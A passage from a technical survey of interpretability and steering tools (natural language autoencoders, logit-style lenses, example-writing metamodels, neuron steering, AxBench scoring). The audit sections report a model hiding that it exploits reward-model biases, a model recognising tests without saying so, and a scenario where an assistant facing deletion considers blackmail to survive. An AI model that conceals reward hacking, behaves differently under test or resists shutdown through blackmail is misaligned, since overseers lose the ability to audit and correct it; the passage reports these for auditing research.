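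The lens has two obvious weaknesses. It averages derivatives over texts, which is only an approximation because derivatives describe small changes and the later layers respond differently in different texts. Its output is also limited to single tokens, and a concept such as "the user is testing me" has no single token.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured how often the lens recovers something that a text implies without stating. In one set of 102 short passages, each evokes a theme. For example, one suggests war by describing letters that stop coming after a telegram. At layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, the lens's ten highest-scoring words included the theme for 10.8% of the passages. Another set has 92 factual prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "bear" in a question about which state's flag shows a large mammal that rhymes with "chair". The lens recovered the step in 20.7% of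 them. Pooling the word lists from eight layers raised these figures to 15.7% and 41.3%, so results from a single layer can seriously understate what the lens can do.

### Natural language autoencoders write descriptions

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of feature strengths with ordinary prose. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description and estimates the original activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, train both models to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the estimate.

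Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the NLA reads. Training then has two stages:

1. In a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads truncated texts and writes down what a language model would need to have in mind to continue them. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each text, and the reconstructor learns to go from summary to activation.
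2. For each new activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same pairs by ordinary regression.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

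This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. With the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it, the text stayed readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the text carries most of the information.

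### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for training data that could have taught it to do this. They found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

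NLAs also gave signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the response in each transcript, and a grader checked the NLA descriptions of those tokens for references to a test. They flagged the transcript if the grader found even one. This rule flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.

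We can't directly check what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether their measure of test awareness changed as expected. Steering the model towards the concept of being tested raised the measure, steering away lowered it, and making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something about test awareness, but it doesn't show that a score of 20% has any absolute meaning. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, NLAs detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled from several thousand usually missed the relevant passage.

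The most demanding test was an automated audit of the Haiku 3.5 version with the reward-model biases. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 such biases, and further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help in any set-up.

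The advantage depended on what else the agents had. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented paper, found the paper almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents uncovered. The layer mattered too, since NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not the reward model behind them.

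### Is a fluent description faithful?

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract claims from the descriptions and check them against the input. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

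The rebuilding error only partly guards against this. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify any single claim. False claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, presumably because naming the wrong chronicle of the right dynasty still moves the rebuilt activation in roughly the right direction. A description can therefore score well even when the details an auditor cares about are wrong.

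It is also hard to tell whether the information comes from the activation. The verbalizer is a full language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In the audit above, it started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held knowledge of the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as the NLA bringing out this latent knowledge. This is still useful to an auditor because it reveals something true about the model, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular activation represents. Linear probes and SAE encoders do little more than take dot products, so they are much less able to add information that the activation doesn't contain.

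A reader can easily catch false claims about the input by rereading it, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed theirs by other means. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits in the NLA description with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is causal evidence that the description had captured a plan.

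The other main limit is compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the second training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Once trained, the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Metamodels write examples that anyone can check

The maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) of De Schamphelaere and colleagues takes a direction and writes text that should activate it, rather than a description of it. Users can check the text by running the original model on it once (a forward pass) and comparing the resulting activations with the direction.

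The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (2, 1, 5) from the earlier French example, the dot product is 2 and the lengths are 1 and 5.48, so the cosine is 0.37. A text's score is the highest cosine among its tokens.

A MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study. It first trains on matched pairs to write text, such as an activation and the words that led up to it, or an SAE feature and the passages that activate it most. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for high cosine similarity. The reward comes directly from the original model, so training needs neither labels nor a learned reconstructor.

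The traditional alternative is to search a corpus for passages that activate the direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the two on activations from 400 passages that the MAEM had not seen, after subtracting the average activation from each activation. The best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached a cosine of 0.60. NLA descriptions, fed back to the model as text, reached 0.64 to 0.74. One MAEM text reached 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The MAEM scored higher partly because it is the only method trained on the cosine itself.

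A fairer comparison measures whether a tool's output helps someone recognise a concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues computed DiffMean vectors for 334 concepts from Wu and colleagues' benchmark, and added 119 steering vectors trained with a different method for personality traits and similar behaviours. They gave each tool's output to a language model, which chose the concept from ten candidates. For the implied themes and unstated steps, which come from the prompt sets described above, a tool succeeded if its output contained the right word.

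| Correct answers (%) | MAEM | NLA | J-lens, one layer | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean vectors | 95.8 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 61.4 |
| Trained steering vectors | 83.7 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| Implied themes | 28.4 | 48.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Unstated steps | 50.0 | 81.5 | 20.7 | 31.5 |

The MAEM and the NLA show no statistically significant difference on either kind of steering vector, although the MAEM's texts are about a quarter as long. The NLA is clearly better at finding an unstated step. The activations in that test come from a model partway through processing a prompt, and a description can name the missing word, whereas an example reveals it only if it happens to use that word.

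MAEMs also read directions that come from fine-tuning. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 small LoRA adapters, each of which made the model write certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". At rank 1, an adapter's two matrices are single vectors, one that detects the trigger and one that produces the effect. When the MAEM received the second vector of an adapter with an ordinary trigger word, 85% of its texts contained one of the hidden words. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the figure fell to 21%, and none of the texts contained the code.

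A successful check shows that a text is enough to activate the direction, but not what else would activate it. Ten texts about happy cats could all activate a direction strongly without revealing that it also responds to sad cats. The SAE experiments suggest that this happens in practice. When the explainer worked from MAEM texts, its descriptions matched only 38% of the new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% when it worked from corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the MAEM texts, because the reward is highest for the single strongest kind of text.

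Eight attempts failed to activate 11% of the features, and 64 attempts still failed for 6.5%. Failures were much more common for features related to lists and tables (29%) than for those related to topics (0.1%), perhaps because a single direction doesn't specify the surrounding context that a list or table feature needs. All these results come from one MAEM for one model.

### Single neurons as ready-made detectors and steering vectors

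SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP, not one entry of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues' point about rotating the residual stream doesn't apply to these neurons, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Each neuron n has a strength aₙ, which depends on the text, and a fixed output vector wₙ. The MLP adds the sum of all aₙwₙ to the residual stream. Like an SAE feature, a neuron therefore has both a detector and a direction, but it needs no extra training.

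The objection is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that this explanation misreads the evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons add instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a password-cracking program and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron didn't mention John. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

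Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested neurons in open-weight models as practical tools. Without labelled examples, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a concept using the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and the J-lens reading of their output vectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the models about as well as vectors from trained methods.

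That detection result is roughly as expected, because a trained classifier can combine many neurons and learn the exact boundary. The steering result is more surprising, but it fits the finding that a neuron's output is easier to interpret than its inputs. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to help an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, reached similarly favourable conclusions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. From a neuron's description alone, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. But the non-activating passages were random text, which is much easier to rule out than a near miss. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons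 more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Most neurons do little when a researcher steers with them one at a time. The *Neuron Persona Library* tested all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B, adding and subtracting each output vector while the model answered "Who are you?". According to a language model that classified the 884,736 replies, Qwen3-8B claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of them, about 4%. One neuron made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." The test used a single question, so the other neurons may well have effects elsewhere. Still, the figure suggests that Shone and Dunlap's method depends heavily on choosing the right neuron.

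### Four kinds of output

Given the same activation, the tools return different kinds of thing:

| Tool | Output | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature or neuron | A number for each token | Compare the numbers with labels |
| J-lens | A ranked list of words | See whether the expected word is near the top |
| NLA | A description | Rebuild the activation, and check the claims against the input |
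| MAEM | Example texts | Run the model on them and measure the cosine |

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested a simulated email exchange in which an AI assistant called Alex is due for deletion at 5 pm. They read the activation at a colon in a timestamp. The J-lens returned "survival", "strategies" and some Chinese words, while the MAEM produced a sentence containing "the threat of imminent deletion in order to survive". The sentence is more informative, but it also makes a more specific claim, so it can be wrong about details that a word list leaves out, such as who is threatening whom.

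Comparing tools on a common scale requires converting some outputs into the form of others, so the test also measures the conversion. If a tool outputs a number per token, its AUROC can be computed directly. An NLA outputs descriptions, so it needs a grader to turn them into a score and a rule for combining tokens. In the blackmail scenario, the rule of using 50 random tokens made the NLA look worse than it was. For the J-lens, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model turn the word list into a short summary before the judge saw it, so a poor summary could hide a good list.

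Length can also skew the comparison, because a longer text has more chances to contain the right word. When success meant using the exact word, the NLA scored 48.0% on the implied themes and the MAEM scored 28.4%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues then asked a judge whether the same outputs named the theme, and subtracted the rate at which the judge found a different passage's theme in them. On this measure, the NLA scored 38.2% and the MAEM 31.4%, a difference too small to show that either tool is better.

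## How is a direction used to change what a model writes?

Most steering tools change an activation h to h + s·v, where v is the direction and s is a number that scales it. The tools differ largely in how they set s. The simplest uses the same s for every token, while others compute it from the activation. Some tools also train v to produce the wanted text instead of merely separating two sets of examples.

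### Adding, clamping, removing and rotating

The French direction from earlier, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), has length 1. One token has the activation (2, 1, 5) and a French reading of 2. Another has (−1, 0.5, 5) and a reading of −0.2.

Addition pushes both tokens by the same amount, so the second token's reading stays 2.2 below the first's at any strength. The experimenter also chooses which tokens to push. Some tools push only the tokens in the model's answer, and others also push those in the question. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried both when steering towards personality traits and found no substantial difference.

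Clamping fixes an SAE feature at a chosen value c. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and the error h − ĥ, changed one feature's strength in the reconstruction from fᵢ to c, and then put the error back:

h′ = ĥ + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ + (h − ĥ) = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ.

The reconstruction cancels out, so clamping feature i to c adds c − fᵢ times the feature's direction to the activation, where fᵢ is the feature's current strength. Suppose the activation is (5, 3, 0.4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (5, 3, 0). The "cat" feature has direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 2. Clamping it to 10 adds 8 to the first entry, which gives (13, 3, 0.4). A token where the feature is already at 10 is unchanged. Without the error term, the result would be (13, 3, 0), and the model would lose whatever the third entry represented. This would happen on every token, whatever the clamp value.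 In their best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest natural value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Projection removes a direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

(If v doesn't have length 1, the second term must be divided by v's squared length.) For the first token, projection has the same effect as adding v with a strength of −2, which brings the French reading to 0. But that addition would also lower the second token's reading from −0.2 to −2.2, whereas projection moves it to 0. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a one-sided version in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that removes positive readings and leaves negative ones alone, so it wouldn't change the second token. Later layers can write the direction back into the residual stream, so projecting at one layer doesn't guarantee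 that the concept stays out.

Rotation turns the activation towards v without changing its length. One way to compute it is to add some amount of v and then shrink the result:

h′ = (h + sv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + sv‖.

The first token's activation has length 5.48 and is at an angle of 69° to v. Adding 3.1v gives (3.86, 3.48, 5), which is at 45° to v but has length 7.21. Scaling this vector back to length 5.48 gives (2.93, 2.64, 3.80). The French reading has risen from 2 to 3.87, but the third entry has fallen from 5 to 3.80, even though v's third entry is 0.

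Addition mostly has the same drawback, because each layer of a modern language model rescales its input to a standard length before working on it. The next layer therefore receives the same input from (3.86, 3.48, 5) as from its shrunken version. The residual stream itself does differ. If the tool leaves the vector 32% too long, everything that later layers add has less influence relative to it. A very large addition can therefore outweigh the rest of the network's work, and rotation prevents this.

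### Strength has no common unit

Scaled directions, CAA and ITI already use different units of strength, and clamping and projection add more. Suppose the raw DiffMean vector is (3, 4, 0), which is five times as long as v. Suppose also that readings along v have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that an SAE feature with detector and direction v never exceeds 8 in a large corpus. Here is what "strength 2" does to the token with activation (2, 1, 5):

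| Convention | Push | French reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 × the direction scaled to length 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Add 2 × the raw difference between the classes | 10 | 12 |
| Add 2 standard deviations | 3 | 5 |
| Clamp the feature to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clamp the feature to 2 × its maximum | 14 | 16 |
| Subtract 2 × the existing component | −4 | −2 |

A push of the same size also has a larger effect at some layers than at others. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far an instruction in the prompt moves a model's activations and found that the distance grows in later layers. A push of 10 could therefore have a very large effect in layers near the input but very little in layers near the output.

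An experimenter who tries the same list of strengths on every tool therefore tests some tools at sensible settings and others far outside their range. Heyman and Vandeputte avoid this in their personality tests by matching the tools on a side effect, the loss of coherence. For each tool, they search for the strength at which an LLM judge gives the steered text a set coherence score, such as 80 out of 100. They then compare how strongly the trait comes through at those strengths, so differences in the tools' units of strength don't affect the comparison.

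### Training the vector on what the model writes

Nothing in the DiffMean formula checks whether adding the vector changes the output. A supervised steering vector starts from the output. The experimenter collects instructions x with answers y that show the concept, adds a vector w at one layer, and adjusts w to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, with h + αw in place of h).

The loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer. If the vector raises the probability of the answer's next word, "dear", from 0.1 to 0.4, that token's contribution to the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the vector, which has as many entries as an activation.

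Rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced with AxBench, uses one vector, w, both to detect a concept and to produce it. During training, it computes the reading ReLU(h·w) at every token, averages the k highest readings, and adds w multiplied by that average. With k = 2 and readings of 0, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 2, so it adds 2w. A penalty on the remaining readings trains the detector to give readings near zero on most tokens. After training, ReFT-r1 detects the concept with the dot product h·w and steers by adding αw with a fixed α. Using the same vector for both could be a drawback, since the cat and happy example showed that the best detector for a concept may not be the best direction to add.

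Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) is more flexible. With a single direction v of length 1, it computes

h′ = h + α(h·w₁ + b − h·v)v,

and α is normally 1. The last term in the brackets takes away the current reading along v, and the first two put a new one in its place. With w₁ = (0, 0, 1) and b = 1, the first French token gets a target of 5 + 1 = 6, so its activation becomes (4.4, 4.2, 5). Two of the earlier interventions are special cases. If w₁ is zero, every token gets the same reading b, as in clamping, and if b is zero as well, the formula is a projection. The full method does this for several directions at once, and Wu, Yu and colleagues use four. It changes only the tokens of the prompt, and the model's attention carries the effect into the answer.

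All three methods learn by imitating sample answers, whereas reference-free preference steering (RePS), from Wu, Yu and colleagues, learns from pairs of answers. Each pair has an ordinary answer y to an instruction and an answer yᶜ that brings in the concept, and training aims to make the model prefer yᶜ while the steering is on. An earlier method of this type, BiPO, measured its progress relative to the unsteered model, which rewards staying close to that model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this makes BiPO less effective when the wanted behaviour is bizarre, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

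RePS drops the comparison. If L is the average log-probability per token of an answer, it tries to raise

Δ⁺ = β·L(yᶜ) − L(y)

while it adds the vector. The weight β is the difference between the two answers' total log-probabilities in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. If the ordinary answer has −40 and the strange one −100, β is 60. Raising L(yᶜ) by 0.1 then improves Δ⁺ by 6, whereas lowering L(y) by 0.1 improves it by only 0.1. The more unlikely the concept, the more of the training effort goes into making it likely.

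RePS also requires the same vector to work in reverse. It applies the one-sided projection described above and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer, which encourages the vector to align with whatever the model uses to express the concept. The loss for a pair is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the sigmoid function and Δ⁻ is the counterpart of Δ⁺ for the reverse case.

RePS also draws a random strength at each training step. Earlier work trained at a single strength and assumed that the effect would scale up or down smoothly. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and two vectors that each steer well for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. These vectors were deliberately trained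 to have these effects, so ordinary ones may be much more predictable. But the supervised loss does not rule out such behaviour, so a vector that passes its tests at one strength needs testing again at another.

### HyperSteer turns an instruction into a vector

Each method so far needs a new data set, and usually a new training run, for every concept. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network once, which then produces a steering vector for any instruction it receives, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax".

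The second network, or hypernetwork, starts as a copy of the model to be steered, without some of its later layers. It reads the instruction, and a small MLP turns its final activation at the last token into a vector. The tool adds this vector to the steered model's activations at every token in one layer. Training uses the supervised loss above, but backpropagates it through the vector to update the hypernetwork. Sun and colleagues used about 16,000 instructions, each with 72 ordinary prompts.

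This method has three versions. The first takes only the instruction as input, so it always produces the same vector for "use C syntax". The second also takes the text of the user's prompt. The third, which works best, uses the steered model's activations on that prompt, so it can produce different vectors for a question about sorting lists and a question about cooking. Even this version applies its vector equally to every token of a given text.

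HyperSteer's performance on new instructions rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training instructions. When trained on the full set, its best version steered better on new instructions than ReFT-r1 did with vectors trained for those same instructions. But the new instructions, like the training ones, came from descriptions of SAE features, so it is unclear how well HyperSteer would work on the longer and messier requests that people write in system prompts.

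HyperSteer takes a request in words, which the user could have put in the prompt instead. Sun and colleagues argue that users can talk a model out of its prompted instructions and that models stop following them over time, while a vector stays in place for the whole text. HyperSteer requires a large training run and access to the model's internals.

### Prompting as steering with a variable push

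Because prompting often works better than steering, Heyman and Vandeputte study how a prompt changes the activations and then try to copy that change.

To measure how an instruction changes a model's activations, researchers first have the model answer a question with the instruction in the prompt, such as one asking for flattery. They then run the model over the same answer with the instruction removed. Because both runs contain the same answer tokens, subtracting the second run's activations from the first's gives a difference Δᵢ for each token i. Adding Δᵢ to the run without the instruction reproduces the prompted activations exactly. In this sense, prompting is already activation steering, but with a vector that nobody chose and that depends on the whole text.

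Adding a constant vector would copy this well if the differences lay along one line and were equally long at every token. The second condition clearly fails. In layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changes the representations of some tokens a lot and hardly affects others. The large changes occur at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the answer could turn either towards flattery or away from it. Once the model has begun a phrase, the rest of that phrase is presumably mostly settled.

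Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), therefore puts a gate in front of the vector. For an activation A, it computes

A′ = A + αλ(A)z, where λ(A) = ReLU(A·w + b).

The vector z sets the direction of the push, and the gate λ sets how far it goes. If w = (1, 0, 0), b = 0 and z is the French direction, the token at (2, 1, 5) has a gate value of 2 and moves to (3.2, 2.6, 5) with α = 1. The token at (−1, 0.5, 5) has a gate value of 0 and does not move at any α. Because w and z are separate, the method avoids ReFT-r1's compromise between detecting and steering.

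There is good reason to expect a gate of this kind to work, because it resembles attention, the only way an instruction can affect another token's activation. The size of that effect depends on a dot product between a vector computed from the token's own activation and another computed from the instruction. In the gate, w stands in for the instruction.

Training goes as follows:

1. Write prompts in pairs, with and without the instruction, and let the model answer the version with it. For each personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte sampled 1,000 such answers.
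2. Have LLM judges grade the answers, and throw out those that are incoherent or don't show the trait.
3. Run the model on the prompt without the instruction, followed by the answer, and adjust w, b and z until the steered activations match the prompted ones. During training, α is the judge's score for how strongly the answer shows the trait.

A small penalty stops the gate from closing on every token. Because of the second step, the method copies only prompts that worked, so it can in principle do better than the prompting it learned from. In a variant of the third step, the experimenter ignores the activations and trains on the probability of the answer, as for a supervised steering vector.

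PSR can steer a single layer, or every layer with a separate gate and vector at each, all trained together. With a single layer, the gated vector scored 9 to 25 points higher out of 100, depending on the model, than a constant vector trained the same way, averaged over three traits at equal coherence. With a vector at every layer, the gate changed the score by −3, +5 and +0.3 points on the three models. There is therefore strong evidence that a push has to vary by token when it is applied at one layer, but only weak evidence when it is applied at every layer.

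A likely explanation is that the model does some of the gating itself. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the steered activations with the prompted ones at each layer. Right after a single-layer push, the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. A few layers later they were closer, and the constant push had begun to take on the prompt's uneven pattern. With the all-layer PSR, activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to those from the original instruction than were activations from a reworded instruction with the same meaning.

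The method does less well with instructions about format. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 types from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a script can check. On the small model Phi-3-mini, a constant vector at one layer left the share of instructions followed at about 12%, the same as no steering, while a gated vector raised it to 63%. The all-layer version reached 69%, and the prompt alone reached 73%. For several types, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, so a single direction can't capture what those instructions do. A fixed vector for "use several sections" also can't specify how many. Combining the gated vector with the prompt gave the best result, 90% on Phi-3-mini, at slightly lower coherence.

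Researchers have made the push conditional in other ways too. Heyman and Vandeputte describe earlier tools that push every token to the same reading. With a target of 4, the two French tokens would get pushes of 2 and 4.2, so the token with the least French gets the largest push. This guards against pushing too hard, but it is nearly the reverse of how a prompt works, since a prompt leaves many tokens alone. The single neurons in the previous section also push conditionally, and Shone and Dunlap call each one a "context-gated steering vector". PSR in effect adds one new neuron to the model and trains it to do what a prompt does.

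### GPT-6 Astra's weight edit was steering

Changing a model's weights can be similar to steering it with a direction, as a widely read experiment from November 2026 shows. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a language model natively reading and writing another network's weights.

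*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) goes through Astra's edit step by step. The small model looped on 93% of the MATH-500 questions, repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It then computed their DiffMean vector and scaled it to length 1 to get a loop direction u.

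Astra then edited the last matrix W of the MLP in two layers. The columns wⱼ of W are the output vectors of the neurons, whose strengths are aⱼ. Astra changed some of the columns to

wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u.

With α = 1 the column no longer writes anything along u. With α = 6, which Astra settled on, a column that used to add 2 along u adds −10, so a neuron that had encouraged looping now works against it. Added up over all columns, the edited layer produces

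Wa + (v·a)u, where vⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ) for the edited columns and 0 for the rest.

The second term steers the model by adding the fixed direction u to the residual stream, scaled at each token by the dot product v·a. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls Astra's edit a special case of context-dependent activation steering. The edit closely resembles PSR, with v acting as the gate's w, except that it has no ReLU and takes its input from the neurons instead of the residual stream. A rank-1 LoRA on the same matrix would have exactly this form.

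Thinking of the edit as steering made it easy to improve. Wang and colleagues made the edit more effective by keeping Astra's direction and training the vector that sets the strength, which they call a sensing vector. Barry chose v with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and barely moves productive tokens. Each linear program took about a minute, while Astra had taken about 8 hours to find v. Barry's version changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

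The direction matters as well as the gate. In Astra's trials on practice problems, editing every column in the two layers with α = 1 raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while a random direction gave 12.5%. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's real reasoning. Barry's results support this, though less strongly, since a direction from real reasoning scored 47.8%.

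This doesn't make Astra's work trivial, but it changes what the experiment is evidence for. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra wrote Python programs and could run the small model on up to 50 batches of text, so it wasn't working from the raw weights alone. It did what a competent engineer who knew about steering might have done. The edit also removed an obstacle instead of adding an ability. Astra did not meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops.

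In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to find the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B that most affect its success on mathematics problems, and trained only those. The training mostly changed weights that multiply activation channels whose values are nearly the same for every token. If such a channel always holds about 7, changing a weight that multiplies it by 0.1 adds about 0.7 to the output, whatever the text is. Editing only these weights therefore has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector. Syed matched the edited model's accuracy by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model.

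Which kind of edit works better depends on how many tokens the model may use to reason. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model solved 39.5% of MATH-500 with Syed's edit and 6.7% with Astra's. With a limit of 32,768, it solved about 46% with Syed's and 52.1% with Astra's. With Astra's edit and Syed's at half strength combined, it solved 62.2% and used half as many tokens as with Astra's alone, so the two edits seem to fix partly different faults.

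## Which tools steer best on the same set of concepts?

Scores for two steering tools are hard to compare if the tools steer towards different concepts, or if only one has a well-chosen steering strength. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, gives every tool the same concepts and questions. In its first results, prompting and fine-tuning outscored nearly every steering tool, and SAEs were far behind. Several teams have since reported much higher scores for steering, though some also changed the test.

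### How AxBench scores a steered answer

The concepts are labels that an automatic pipeline wrote for SAE features. Wu and colleagues drew 500 of them for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, which are open models from Google with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Tools that learn from examples get up to 144 per concept, while the SAE gets none and steers with the feature that the label describes. The test of each concept has three steps:

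1. Draw ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of requests to chat assistants.
2. Steer the model at 14 strengths and let it write up to 128 tokens in reply to each instruction. Each strength is a multiple of the largest reading found for that tool's direction, so a tool with a long vector and a tool with a short one both get a sensible range.
3. Use five of the instructions to find the best strength for this concept, and report the score at that strength on the other five.

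In the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt to elicit the concept, and this prompt goes before the instruction. Prompting and fine-tuning have no steering strength to set.

GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

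score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, or 0 if any rating is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes these examples. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China described Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0.

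The instruction rating is lenient because it measures only whether an answer is on topic, so a tool would lose no points for making the model give wrong answers that stay on topic.

Neither the judge nor people are very reliable at this task, and the judge is about as reliable as a person. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, five people each rated 30 steered answers for AxBench. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging over thousands of answers cancels such random disagreements, but it does not remove a consistent preference for one tool's style.

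### The results of January 2025

Wu and colleagues reported the following averages, here also split by model:

| Tool | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | All four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
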